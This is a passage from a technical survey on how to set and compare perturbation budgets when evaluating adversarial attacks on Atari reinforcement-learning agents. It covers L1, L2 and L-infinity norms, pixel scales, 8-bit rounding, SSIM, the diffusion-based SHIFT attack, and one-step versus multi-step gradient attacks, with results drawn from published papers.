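Their Pong example fits this explanation. The best L1 perturbation draws a false ball below the real one, and the DQN misses the real ball. Drawing the false ball uses little of the L1 budget. Pong's ball is about 2 by 4 pixels on the raw screen, covers less than two pixels of area in an 84 by 84 frame, and is about 0.6 brighter than the background. A false ball therefore uses about 1 unit of budget per frame, or 4 for the whole stack, out of the 28.2 available at ε = 0.001.

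An L2 attacker with a radius of 0.168 could draw only a faint ball in a single frame, because a ball at full brightness has an L2 norm of roughly 0.5 or more. The L-infinity attacker can't draw a ball, because brightening the background by 0.001 leaves it looking like background.

### How much of the L1 advantage is built in

The L1 attacker's success at equal ε is partly a consequence of how the rule sets the budgets. If no input changes by more than ε, the sum of the squared changes is at most dε², so the L2 norm is at most ε√d. And the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the L1 norm of any perturbation to √d times its L2 norm:

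‖η‖₁ ≤ √d × ‖η‖₂ ≤ √d × ε√d = εd

The allowed sets are therefore nested. Leaving pixel limits aside, an L2 attacker can use every perturbation open to an L-infinity attacker, and an L1 attacker can use all of those and more. The best L1 attack can't be worse than the best attack under either of the other norms. The one-step gains always come out in the same order too, whatever the gradient:

ε × (sum of absolute slopes) ≤ ε√d × (length of the gradient) ≤ εd × (largest absolute slope)

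How far apart they are depends on the gradient. Suppose only 100 of the 28,224 inputs affect the loss, all with a slope of 1, and compare this with a loss that has a slope of 1 in every input. At ε = 0.001, the first-order gains are:

| Inputs that affect the loss | L-infinity, 0.001 | L2, 0.168 | L1, 28.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.68 | 28.2 |
| All 28,224 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 |

With 100 sensitive inputs, the L1 attack gains 282 times as much as the L-infinity attack, because the L-infinity attacker can't use the allowance of the other 28,124 inputs on the sensitive ones. When all inputs matter equally, the norms give equal gains. The measured gap between norms therefore mostly reflects how concentrated the victim's gradient is, and isn't evidence that changing a few pixels is generally a more efficient attack.

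The L1 gain of 28.2 assumes that the steepest pixels have room to move within the pixel range. If the 100 sensitive pixels all have a value of 0.9 and a positive slope, each can rise by only 0.1, so the attacker can gain at most 10, however large the budget.

Increasing ε also eventually stops helping the L1 attacker. At ε = 0.01 the L1 budget is 282, but 100 black pixels can increase by at most 100 in total, so the gain is 100. At the same ε, the L2 gain is 16.8 and the L-infinity gain is 1, and both can still grow with a larger ε.

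A dark screen can also produce different gains under norms that would otherwise tie. Suppose every pixel is black, half the slopes are +1 and half are −1. Black pixels can't get darker, so the attacker can use only the 14,112 pixels whose slope is +1. At ε = 0.001, the L-infinity gain falls to 14.1. The L2 attacker can redistribute the budget over the usable pixels and gain 20.0, and the L1 attacker still gains 28.2 by turning 28 of them white.

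The nesting still holds under these limits as long as all three attackers must keep pixel values between 0 and 1. The L1 step stays within this range because it moves each pixel to the end of its range. The formulas for the other two norms can give values outside it, so an evaluator has to clip their results. Without clipping, an L-infinity attacker can lower a black pixel's value below 0, which an L1 attacker who respects the range can't do.

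The budgets explain only part of the L1 result. The nesting applies to the best attack under each norm, but the experiment used a single step computed from the slopes at the clean picture. An L-infinity step of 0.001 stays close to that picture, while an L1 step pushes pixels across their whole range, where the slopes may be different. The L1 step could have failed for this reason, so its success is an empirical finding.

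Recent work on image classifiers suggests that the weak point of such a step is its choice of pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attackers who may change a fixed number of pixels to any value. It treats the sign of the gradient as the most reliable guide to which way to push a pixel. But on robustly trained classifiers for ImageNet, a large photo collection, the pixels ranked highest by gradient are not reliably the best ones to change. Its attack therefore uses the gradient to propose pixels and checks the actual loss before accepting them. If the same is true of Atari agents, the 2017 experiment may have understated what an L1 attacker can do, particularly against robustly trained victims.

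The ranking of the norms reverses if an evaluator uses the same radius for all three. The L2 norm of a perturbation is never smaller than its L-infinity norm, and its L1 norm is never smaller than its L2 norm. With a radius of 0.001, the L-infinity attacker can therefore make any perturbation the other two can. In the example with 100 sensitive inputs, the gains become 0.1 for L-infinity, 0.01 for L2 and 0.001 for L1.

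A claim that one norm is more harmful than another at equal epsilon is meaningless without the rule for scaling epsilon between norms. It is safer to compare victims within each norm, for example by the budget at which each victim's return falls by 50 percent.

### Papers that use other conventions

*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) uses epsilon directly as the L2 radius, without the factor of √d. Its one-step L2 perturbation is ε × g / ‖g‖₂. Its Pong illustration of the two norms uses an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and an L2 budget of 2.4, for victim agents that take the usual stack of four frames as input.

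A uniform change of 0.03 to all 28,224 values has an L2 length of 0.03 × 168 = 5.04, more than twice the L2 budget of 2.4, even though 2.4 is 80 times 0.03. In the convention of Huang and colleagues, a radius of 2.4 corresponds to an epsilon of 2.4/168 = 0.014. Treating 2.4 as an epsilon in that convention would give a radius of 2.4 × 168 = 403, but the distance between an all-black and an all-white stack is 168.

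Neither budget contains the other. The L2 attacker can turn five pixels from black to white, which the L-infinity attacker can't do, and the L-infinity attacker can change every pixel by 0.03, which exceeds the L2 budget. A difference in return between the two attacks could therefore come from the norm, the size of the budget or both.

Inkawhich and colleagues mainly studied how much an attacker needs to know. They assumed an attacker who can alter the victim's frames but can't see the victim's weights or run the game. The attacker trains a substitute network on whatever signals it can intercept, and computes gradients for that network. One substitute predicts the next frame, another predicts future rewards, and a third imitates the victim's actions.

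They tested these attacks on DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, at five budgets per game, and averaged the returns over ten episodes. Even small random noise had hurt their ordinary agents, so they trained the victims with noise so that any loss would come from the computed perturbation. The imitator was about as damaging as a separate agent trained on the same game, under both norms. The reward predictor generally needed a larger budget, and the next-frame predictor was weaker still except in Breakout, where the next frame is fully predictable. Taking several gradient steps instead of one helped little with any of these substitutes.

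Their pictures of the perturbations are more useful for choosing a norm. The L2 perturbations from the imitator and the reward predictor look much like those from the separately trained agent. Those from the next-frame predictor are stronger around the ball and paddles but less concentrated there. An L-infinity perturbation hides such differences because the sign function changes a pixel with a slope of 0.0001 by the same amount as one with a slope of 10.

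Some attacks have no strict budget at all. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PGN*, train a network to produce perturbations directly, so that the attacker doesn't have to compute a gradient at each step of the game. Part of its training loss is a penalty on size:

penalty = max(‖η‖₂ − C, 0), with C = 0.1

The penalty is zero for L2 lengths up to 0.1 and grows with the excess. Another term, with a weight of 0.01, also favors small perturbations. The network can still exceed 0.1 if this makes the attack sufficiently more effective, so the threshold is a budget only if a later step rescales the output.

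Li and colleagues compared PGN with FGSM at ε = 0.1 on DQN agents. The two values of 0.1 measure different things. If FGSM's limit applies to each pixel, as usual, and the victim takes four frames, FGSM's perturbation can have an L2 length of 16.8, or 168 times PGN's threshold. The table lists average returns over ten episodes, with PGN in its targeted, autoencoder-based version:

| Game | No attack | FGSM | PGN |
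|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| MsPacman | 2,155 | 519 | 210 |
| Space Invaders | 719 | 258.5 | 285 |
| Qbert | 5,460 | 225 | 125 |

The paper's image-quality figures cast doubt on the apparent result that PGN does about as much damage as FGSM with a far smaller perturbation. These figures are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR), defined as 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared change) for pixels between 0 and 1. If no pixel changes by more than 0.1, the mean squared change is at most 0.01 and the PSNR is at least 20 decibels, but the reported values for FGSM range from 6 to 18. An L2 length of 0.1 over 28,224 values would give about 65 decibels, but the reported values for PGN range from 12 to 22.

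Either the perturbations were much larger than the stated limits, or the paper measured perturbation size and image quality on different pixel scales. The returns show that PGN can make these agents play badly, but not that it does so with smaller perturbations.

### Converting a budget

An L-infinity budget of 1/255 is common in Atari papers. These are the L2 and L1 budgets just large enough to include everything it allows:

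| Input | d | L-infinity | L2 (ε√d) | L1 (εd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 84 by 84 frame | 7,056 | 0.0039 | 84/255 = 0.329 | 7,056/255 = 27.7 |
| Stack of four frames | 28,224 | 0.0039 | 168/255 = 0.659 | 28,224/255 = 110.7 |

A converted L2 or L1 budget is therefore usable only with the number of inputs beside it.

The conversion doesn't make the budgets equivalent. An L2 budget of 0.329 on one frame also allows the attacker to change a single pixel by 0.329, or 84 levels of an 8-bit image. The largest L2 budget that stays within an L-infinity budget of 1/255 is also 1/255, or about 0.0039. Any L2 budget between 0.0039 and 0.329 allows some perturbations that the L-infinity budget forbids, and forbids some that the L-infinity budget allows.

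Which end of this range to use depends on the kind of result. A successful attack still succeeds under any budget that includes its perturbation, so the converted budget must be large enough to contain that perturbation. For example, if an L-infinity attack at 1/255 makes a single-frame agent lose every game, an L2 attack with a radius of 0.329 can do the same.

A guarantee works the other way. A proof that no perturbation of a certain size changes the victim's action covers only budgets that fit entirely inside the proven one:

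| Proven budget | L-infinity budget it covers | L2 budget it covers | L1 budget it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε | ε | ε | ε |
| L2, r | r/√d | r | r |
| L1, b | b/d | b/√d | b |

*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) reports attacks in L-infinity but guarantees in L2, so comparing them requires converting between the two norms. Its agents use randomized smoothing, in which the agent adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of its input, cleans each copy with a denoising network, and takes the action with the most votes across the copies. A small perturbation can't shift the votes by much, so the margin between the leading action and the runner-up gives a radius within which the chosen action can't change. The guarantee is in L2 because the noise is equally strong in all directions.

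For the version built on a RADIAL agent, they report a certified radius of 0.1044 in Pong. If the agent takes one frame as input, like the SA-DQN agents whose code they built on, this radius covers an L-infinity budget of 0.1044/84 = 0.0012, less than a third of one 8-bit level. Their attacks on the same agent use L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.05, at least eight times as large.

Under an iterated attack adapted to smoothing, the agent's Pong return stayed at 20.8 or above at all of these budgets, though a different attack reduced it to 14.0 at a budget of 0.05. The guarantee doesn't cover any of the budgets tested.

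These conversions give the worst case. An evaluator who still has the perturbations can measure them in all three norms. For FGSM, the measured values are usually close to the worst case, because the attack changes nearly every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε unless clipping prevents it. They can be far below the worst case for attacks that take several gradient steps, or for an L2 attack that concentrates its changes on the ball in the game.

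### Why most Atari papers use L-infinity

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes L-infinity as the common choice for image-based tasks such as Atari, and L2 as often preferred when the agent receives physical measurements. The *RoAd-RL* software makes a similar division, using L2 for agents with continuous actions, such as the force applied by a motor. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an iterated attack at 1/255 as its baseline on Pong.

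L-infinity is practical for images. The budget means the same thing for one frame as for four, most preprocessing leaves it unchanged, and enforcing it only requires clipping each pixel. It also suits the methods behind SA-DQN and RADIAL, which calculate how far the network's outputs can move when every pixel may vary within a fixed interval, because those intervals are exactly an L-infinity budget. After researchers published robustly trained agents with results at 1/255, others had good reason to attack those agents under the same norm.

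L2 is still used mainly where randomized smoothing provides the guarantee. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train DQN agents to widen the gap between their two highest Q-values, and test them on Freeway, Bank Heist and a one-point version of Pong. The attacker's L2 budget for a whole episode ranges from 12.75 to 89.25 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or 0.05 to 0.35 on the 0–1 scale. They conclude that Atari agents are inherently more robust to such attacks than their pole-balancing and driving agents.

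Converting the budget casts doubt on that conclusion. Changing every pixel of a single 84 by 84 frame by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.329. Wang and colleagues' largest budget is therefore enough to change about one frame per episode this much, whereas an ordinary L-infinity evaluation perturbs every frame. The pole-balancing agent receives as few as four numbers per step, and the attacks on it had budgets of up to 1. Some of the apparent robustness on Atari probably comes from the small budget rather than from the agents.

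L2 limits are also still used in reinforcement learning more broadly. For example, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* trains and tests agents against perturbations within an L2 radius. Recent Atari results under an L1 budget seem to be rare.

L1 is still a sensible choice if the threat is a few faulty or manipulated pixels. Huang and colleagues recommend it for cases where the change doesn't have to be imperceptible. Its drawback as a robustness test is that the attacker can draw objects, such as a false ball in Pong. A person who saw only the altered screen might also have followed that ball, so losing the point isn't clear evidence of a flaw in the network. With an L-infinity budget of 1/255, the attacker can't draw such a ball, and a human player would still see the same game.

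## Setting the size of the budget: pixel scale, 8-bit rounding and visibility

After choosing a norm, the evaluator has to choose the size of the budget. The same number can mean two very different budgets depending on the pixel scale, and a very small budget may allow only changes that are too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file. If the budget is so large that every agent loses its whole score, or so small that no agent loses any, the evaluator can't use the test to distinguish the agents.

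### Two pixel scales

The standard pipeline stores pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 and gives them to the network on a scale from 0 to 1. One gray level, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, is therefore 1 on the first scale and 1/255, or about 0.0039, on the second.

Mixing up the scales makes a budget wrong by a factor of 255. Some implementations divide by 255 inside the network, so the attack code works on values from 0 to 255. A budget of 0.01 is then only 0.01/255 ≈ 0.00004 on the 0–1 scale, and even a fragile agent will probably look robust. The opposite mistake is to set a budget of 1, meaning one gray level, for frames on the 0–1 scale, which lets the attacker turn every pixel black or white.

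Neither mistake stops the program, because the gradient has the same sign on both scales and FGSM runs normally. The code may also clip perturbed frames to the range from 0 to 1 when the values run up to 255. Every pixel brighter than 1 then drops to 1, so the victim gets an almost black screen and the attack appears highly effective at any budget. To catch these errors, the evaluator can print the largest value in a clean frame and the largest difference between the clean and the perturbed frame.

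L1 and L2 budgets also differ by a factor of 255 between the two pixel scales. Measures that square the changes differ by a factor of 255² = 65,025.

### What rounding to 8 bits erases

Suppose a stored pixel has the value 100 and the attacker adds 0.001 on the 0–1 scale, which is 0.255 gray levels. If the program then rounds 100.255 to the nearest level, the result is 100 and the perturbation is gone. A change has to reach half a gray level, or 1/510 ≈ 0.00196, to survive:

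| Change to the pixel | In gray levels | After rounding to the nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.255 | no change |
| 0.0019 | 0.48 | no change |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 1 level (0.0039) |
| 1/255 | 1 | 1 level (0.0039) |
| 0.005 | 1.275 | 1 level (0.0039) |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 3 levels (0.0118) |

Rounding can also enlarge a perturbation. It almost doubles a change of 0.002 and pushes a change of 0.01 over a budget of 0.01. Budgets of a whole number of gray levels avoid this problem. With a budget of three levels, for example, a pixel that starts at a whole level is still within three levels of its original value after rounding.

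Many programming languages drop the decimals when they convert to whole numbers, instead of rounding to the nearest. An FGSM perturbation of 0.001 changes a pixel value of 100 to 100.255 or 99.745, which then become 100 and 99. The perturbation disappears where it brightens a pixel and becomes almost four times as large where it darkens one. An evaluator who wants to test 8-bit frames should therefore round to the nearest whole number before converting.

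The threshold of 1/510 applies to pixels already at a whole level. Shrinking the screen produces fractional values, so an attacker who perturbs the image after shrinking but before rounding can sometimes change a pixel with a smaller perturbation. For example, a pixel at 100.4 rounds to 100, but adding 0.255 takes it to 100.655, which rounds to 101. If the fractional parts were spread evenly, a shift of 0.255 levels would change about a quarter of the pixels by a full level. However, Atari backgrounds are mostly flat, so large areas share the same fractional part, and a uniform shift changes either all of such an area or none of it.

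### Two readings of an attack below one gray level

The L-infinity attack of Huang and colleagues at ε = 0.001 often cut the return by half or more, but it worked only because they added the perturbation after converting the frames to decimals. Saving the perturbed frames as 8-bit images before passing them to the victim would have rounded the perturbation away and left the return unchanged. The perturbation from their L1 attack at the same ε would have survived rounding, because it changes a few pixels by most of their range.

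One reading is that the attack is a valid test of the network's sensitivity. The network accepts any decimal value, and a large loss at a budget of 0.001 means its outputs change steeply around ordinary frames. Such small budgets also help compare agents that all collapse at a budget of one gray level.

The other reading is about what an attacker could do in practice. An 8-bit image can't represent the perturbation, so an attacker couldn't deliver it through a screenshot, an 8-bit video feed or the agent's stored frames. They would have to alter the decimal values just before they enter the network, and anyone who can do that could probably change the chosen action directly. The result is good evidence that the network is fragile, but it doesn't show that altering an 8-bit image would harm its performance.

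An evaluator can find out which reading applies by running the attack with and without rounding. This is worthwhile even at a budget of 1/255, because an attack that takes several small steps may change a pixel by 0.4 of a level, which rounding erases, or by 0.6, which rounding increases to a full level. Even after rounding, the attacker can choose among 3^7,056 permitted versions of a single 84 by 84 frame, since each pixel has three possible values.

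### Floors and ceilings

Oikarinen and colleagues tested their RADIAL agents at three whole-level budgets. They attacked every frame with ten-step PGD and averaged the returns over 20 games. These are their results for Pong:

| Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.85 |
| Vanilla A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | −17.85 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.75 |
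| RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The vanilla DQN already gets the lowest possible score, −21, at a budget of 1/255. A second DQN that was twice as fragile would get the same score. To rank the two, the evaluator has to use budgets smaller than one gray level, where the attack serves only to measure sensitivity.

RADIAL-DQN gets the maximum score at every budget in the table, so the table doesn't show how much more it could withstand. A more robust agent would get the same scores, and only a budget above 5/255 could distinguish the two.

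The choice of budget also changes how useful robust training appears. At 1/255 or 3/255, the vanilla A3C agent looks as robust as the two robustly trained agents. At 5/255, it loses almost every point, and so does SA-DQN. The A3C agent's perfect scores at the smaller budgets show only that this particular attack failed, since Oikarinen and colleagues estimate its worst-case score at 1/255 to be −21.

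### A curve instead of a point

RoadRunner, a chase game with much higher scores, separates the agents better than Pong. The return drop is in brackets:

| Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Budget that halves the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN | 43,390 | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | below 1/255 |
| Vanilla A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 (10%) | 3,025 (91%) | 350 (99%) | 1/255 to 3/255 |
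| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 (3%) | 20,170 (56%) | 3,350 (93%) | 1/255 to 3/255 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 (0%) | 39,560 (11%) | 23,820 (46%) | above 5/255 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 (8%) | 29,920 (14%) | 31,545 (9%) | above 5/255 |

At 1/255, the average scores of SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN are 145 points apart, far less than the uncertainty in either average. At 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scores seven times as much as SA-DQN. Both agents were trained against perturbations of up to 1/255, so the result at that budget mainly shows whether the training worked. Results at larger budgets show how well the agents withstand perturbations beyond those used in training.

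The ranking of two agents can reverse when the budget changes. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN beats RADIAL-A3C at 3/255 but loses to it at 5/255. In BankHeist, the vanilla A3C agent outscores RADIAL-A3C by 1,102.5 to 975 at 1/255, but loses by 534.5 to 949 at 3/255. Two evaluators who each reported only one of these budgets could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether RADIAL training helped the A3C agent, even if both measured correctly.

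The budget that halves the return conveniently summarizes the curve of return against budget, and it avoids floor and ceiling effects as long as the tested budgets lie on both sides of it. With only three budgets, we can often give only a range. Adding 2/255 would narrow the range for vanilla A3C and SA-DQN, and 8/255 might be enough to find the halving budget for the RADIAL agents.

A flat curve can also come from a weak agent. RADIAL trains the network to keep a margin between the output ranges of different actions, normally half the difference between their Q-values. In a side experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues raised this to three quarters, and the RoadRunner agent scored 4,870 both without an attack and at all three budgets. They think the policy collapsed into something simple. Its return drop is zero, but the normal RADIAL-DQN scores almost five times as much under the strongest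 attack.

### When the return rises under attack

Sometimes an agent scores more under attack than without one, or more at a larger budget than at a smaller one. Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets a point for each crossing, has two examples:

| Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 |

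Oikarinen and colleagues saw the same pattern with RADIAL-PPO agents on CoinRun and Jumper, two benchmark games with computer-generated levels. On CoinRun's training levels, the average return was 7.12 without an attack and 7.34 under an attack with a budget of 5/255.

They attribute this to PGD being optimized only to change the agent's actions. The agent's original play was probably not the best possible, so different actions can lead to a higher score. They consider this a weakness of untargeted PGD, which pushes the agent away from its preferred action without steering it towards a bad one.

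The explanation is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it because chance could account for all three gains. RADIAL-DQN's gain of 0.2 on Freeway is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.23. SA-DQN's gain of 0.05 is one extra crossing in 20 games. On CoinRun, the gain of 0.22 is only about one standard error, even with 1,000 episodes per result.

Every perturbation within 3/255 is also within 5/255, so the lowest return an attacker can force never rises with the budget. If the measured return rises by more than chance could explain, the attack is not the strongest possible. RADIAL-A3C's RoadRunner return is 29,920 at 3/255 and 31,545 at 5/255, so 29,920 is the better estimate of what an attacker could achieve at both budgets. It is sensible to publish the measured curve and mark such points on it.

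### What a norm says about visibility

Researchers often justify a small budget by saying that people can't see the perturbation. For one gray level per pixel this is reasonable, but at larger budgets a norm is a poor guide to what a person would notice. It is also a poor guide to whether the game in the picture has changed. Compare three changes to a single 84 by 84 Pong frame, on the 0–1 scale. For the ball, assume that moving it darkens two pixels by 0.6 and brightens two others by the same amount:

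| Change | L-infinity | L2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gray level on every pixel | 0.0039 | 0.33 | 0.000015 |
| Noise of 15 gray levels on every pixel | 0.059 | 4.94 | 0.0035 |
| Ball moved to another place | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.0002 |

Moving the ball is ten times as large a change as the noise under the L-infinity norm, but only a quarter as large under L2. The noise makes the frame look worse but leaves the ball in place, while moving the ball keeps the frame looking normal but changes which action the agent should take.

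Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes, or the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values:

MSE = (η₁² + η₂² + … + η_d²) / d = ‖η‖₂² / d

It therefore contains the same information as the L2 norm when the number of inputs is known. Neither measure depends on where the changes are or what surrounds them.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes the surroundings into account. It compares the two pictures in small windows and averages the results:

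SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of the clean and the perturbed window, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows, which measures whether the same pixels are bright in both. The constants prevent division by zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on the 0–1 scale. Identical pictures have an SSIM of 1.

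All three changes below have an L-infinity norm of 15/255 and the same mean squared error, but their SSIM differs widely:

| Change to a window | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel of a flat gray area from 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Random noise of ±15/255 on a flat area | 0.21 |
| The same noise on a detailed area (standard deviation 0.2) | 0.96 |

This agrees with ordinary experience, since noise is more noticeable on a plain background than on a busy one. Most Atari screens have large plain areas, so noise should be relatively easy to see on them.

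### An attack reported with both measures

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses MSE and SSIM to compare the visibility of several attacks. The paper's own attack, AAT, is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on 40,000 recorded episodes of other attacks. It takes recent frames, actions and perturbations and produces the next perturbation without computing a gradient during the game. A second network estimates how much better than average a perturbation can do in each state (the advantage), and AAT uses this estimate to favor more damaging perturbations.

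In Breakout, AAT lowered a DQN's return from 356 to 7, while FGSM lowered it to 34. In Pong, the DQN scored −21.0 under AAT and −20.3 under FGSM. The minimum score in Pong is −21, which leaves little room for a difference between the attacks to appear.

He et al. set AAT's L2 budget for Atari to 1.5 but don't state the pixel scale. Their victims take four 84×84 frames as input. On the 0–1 scale, the budget allows a change of 1.5/√(4×84×84) = 0.009, or 2.3 gray levels, to every value. The attacker could instead turn two pixels from black to white. On the 0–255 scale, the budget is just enough to change two pixels by one gray level each. A change that small would be unlikely to damage the returns as the attack does, so the 0–1 scale is much more likely.

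The MSE is therefore uncertain too. A perturbation that uses the whole budget has an MSE of 1.5²/28,224 = 0.00008 if the budget and the MSE are both on the 0–1 scale. The same perturbation has an MSE of 5.2 in squared gray levels.

In example frames from Pong and Chopper Command, He and colleagues found that AAT produced the smallest perturbations and FGSM left clear traces of noise. They add that a smaller FGSM perturbation would be less visible but also less effective, so the comparison depends on the budget they gave FGSM. They also observed that SSIM and MSE can disagree, as when a rival attack that uses a generative network produced natural-looking frames with a high SSIM despite a large MSE.

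They also ran automatic detectors on 1,000 perturbed frames from each attack. In Pong, one detector flagged 83 percent of the FGSM frames and 45 percent of the AAT frames. Without the false-alarm rate on clean frames, it's hard to judge how useful the detector would be.

### Changing what the frame shows

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, raises the more basic objection that attacks within norm budgets barely change what a picture shows. In its driving simulator example, PGD at 15/255 covers the picture in obvious noise, but the pedestrians remain where they were. Some recent defences exploit this by using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, to recover the true frame before the agent acts.

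The paper defines a perturbation as changing a frame's content if the perturbed frame is closer to some other frame the game can produce than to the true frame. A Pong frame with faint noise is still closest to the original, but a clean picture with the ball elsewhere is closest to a different frame.

The researchers' attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to make such pictures. It works in two stages:

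1. Before the attack, they train the diffusion model on recorded play, so that it can generate a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions. They also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, on normal frames. It rebuilds unusual frames badly, so its error is a rough measure of how unrealistic a frame is.
2. During the game, the diffusion model turns random noise into a frame in five steps. At each step, the attack adjusts the picture so that the victim will choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state, and then adjusts it again to reduce the autoencoder's error.

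SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and changes individual details. In Freeway, for example, it adds a car that isn't there, so the agent slows down. SHIFT-I builds on the false frames it has already shown, which produces a consistent but imaginary game. It can show the agent a clear road while a real car is in front of it.

The researchers compared SHIFT with PGD on a Freeway agent called DP-DQN, which cleans its input with a diffusion model. They attacked every frame and averaged the returns over ten runs:

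| Attack | Return | Actions changed | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 |

SHIFT also defeated agents trained to be robust. SA-DQN kept its perfect Pong score against PGD at 3/255 in the RADIAL tests, but lost every game 21–0 under SHIFT-O. In Freeway, SHIFT-O cut SA-DQN's return to 19.4.

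A budget 15 times as large should let an attacker change at least as many actions, but the share of actions changed in the PGD rows didn't rise. PGD was probably not finding the best perturbations against this defence, so the table may understate what an attacker could do within a norm budget.

SHIFT-O has a higher SSIM than PGD at 1/255, even though SHIFT-O can add a car and PGD leaves every car in place. SSIM is averaged over windows of the picture, and a car covers too few of them to affect the average much. SSIM is a better guide than a norm to how noisy a picture looks, but it is no better at showing whether the game has changed.

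The researchers describe a three-way trade-off between changing the content, staying consistent with the frames the agent has already received, and staying close to the true frames. They argue that existing attacks achieve only two of these at a time. PGD with a small budget doesn't change the content, SHIFT-O can make objects appear or vanish abruptly, and SHIFT-I drifts away from the real game. They observed this pattern only in the attacks they examined, and they leave open whether a better attack could achieve all three.

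### The case for keeping norm budgets

The best reason for a small norm budget on Atari is that it keeps the game in the picture the same, so a worse action reflects a weakness in the agent. Hiding the attack matters little, because people don't normally watch the small gray frames that enter the network. SHIFT raises the same problem as the false ball in Pong. If SHIFT-O adds a car to the road, a careful human player would stop too. The return drop under SHIFT therefore reflects both the network's weaknesses and false information that would mislead anyone.

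A norm budget is also easy to check, because anyone with the clean and perturbed frames can subtract one from the other. To check SHIFT's definition of a content change, an evaluator would need to know every frame the game can produce. SHIFT calls this intractable and uses substitutes such as an autoencoder's error. That error depends on the autoencoder's training, so another laboratory could get a different value for the same frame.

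SHIFT has no common budget either. Its guidance strength sets how strongly the attack pushes towards bad actions, and the researchers chose it separately for different games and defences. In Pong they used 3.5 against the vanilla DQN and the two agents with diffusion defences, and 2 against the others. A higher guidance strength changes more actions but makes the frames less realistic. Two agents' returns under SHIFT may therefore come from attacks of different strength, whereas two returns under PGD at 3/255 share the same limit.

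Finally, "all realistic frames" has no simple mathematical description, so the proofs of robustness that work for norm budgets can't cover it.

SHIFT still poses a real threat. SA-DQN's collapse in Pong is clear evidence that robustness within a norm budget doesn't protect an agent from convincing false frames. An evaluator who cares about that threat should test it separately from the norm-budget curve, ideally also measuring how many points a human player loses when shown the same frames.

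## One gradient step or many

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean frame, and uses the whole budget in that direction. PGD takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Two evaluators can therefore measure very different return drops for the same agent, even with the same norm and budget. The number of steps often makes no difference for an undefended agent, but it can determine whether a robustly trained agent wins or loses at Pong.

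### How a single step can miss

The gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. It changes as the pixels change, because units inside the network switch on and off and the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others. If the loss were linear in the pixels, taking more than one step would add nothing.

Take a single pixel and measure its change η in units of the budget, so that η can run from −1 to 1. Suppose the change in the loss is (with invented numbers):

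6.5η − 10η²

The slope at the clean frame is 6.5, so FGSM moves the pixel to η = 1. This lowers the loss by 3.5 and makes the victim more confident in its original action, whereas the straight-line estimate was a 6.5 rise in loss. The loss is highest at η = 0.325, where it is 1.06 above its clean value.

Ten PGD steps of 0.1 get close to that point. The slope is positive at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the first four steps move the pixel up to 0.4. The slope at 0.4 is −1.5, so the fifth step moves it back to 0.3. The pixel then alternates between 0.3 and 0.4 and ends at 0.4, where the loss is 1.0 above its clean value.

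With a tenth of the budget, FGSM would have stopped at η = 0.1 and raised the loss by 0.55, the most any attack could achieve with that budget. A single step therefore becomes less reliable as the budget grows, because it is more likely to overshoot.

### The algorithms

Let x be the clean frame (or stack), xₖ the perturbed one after k steps, J the attack loss and ∇J its gradient with respect to the input. The preferred action in the loss is the one the victim chose on the clean frame, and it stays the same at every step. K-step PGD uses a step size α and works as follows:

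1. Start from the clean frame, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current frame and take a step: xₖ + α × sign(∇J(xₖ)).
3. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its clean value back to that limit, and any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until K steps are complete.

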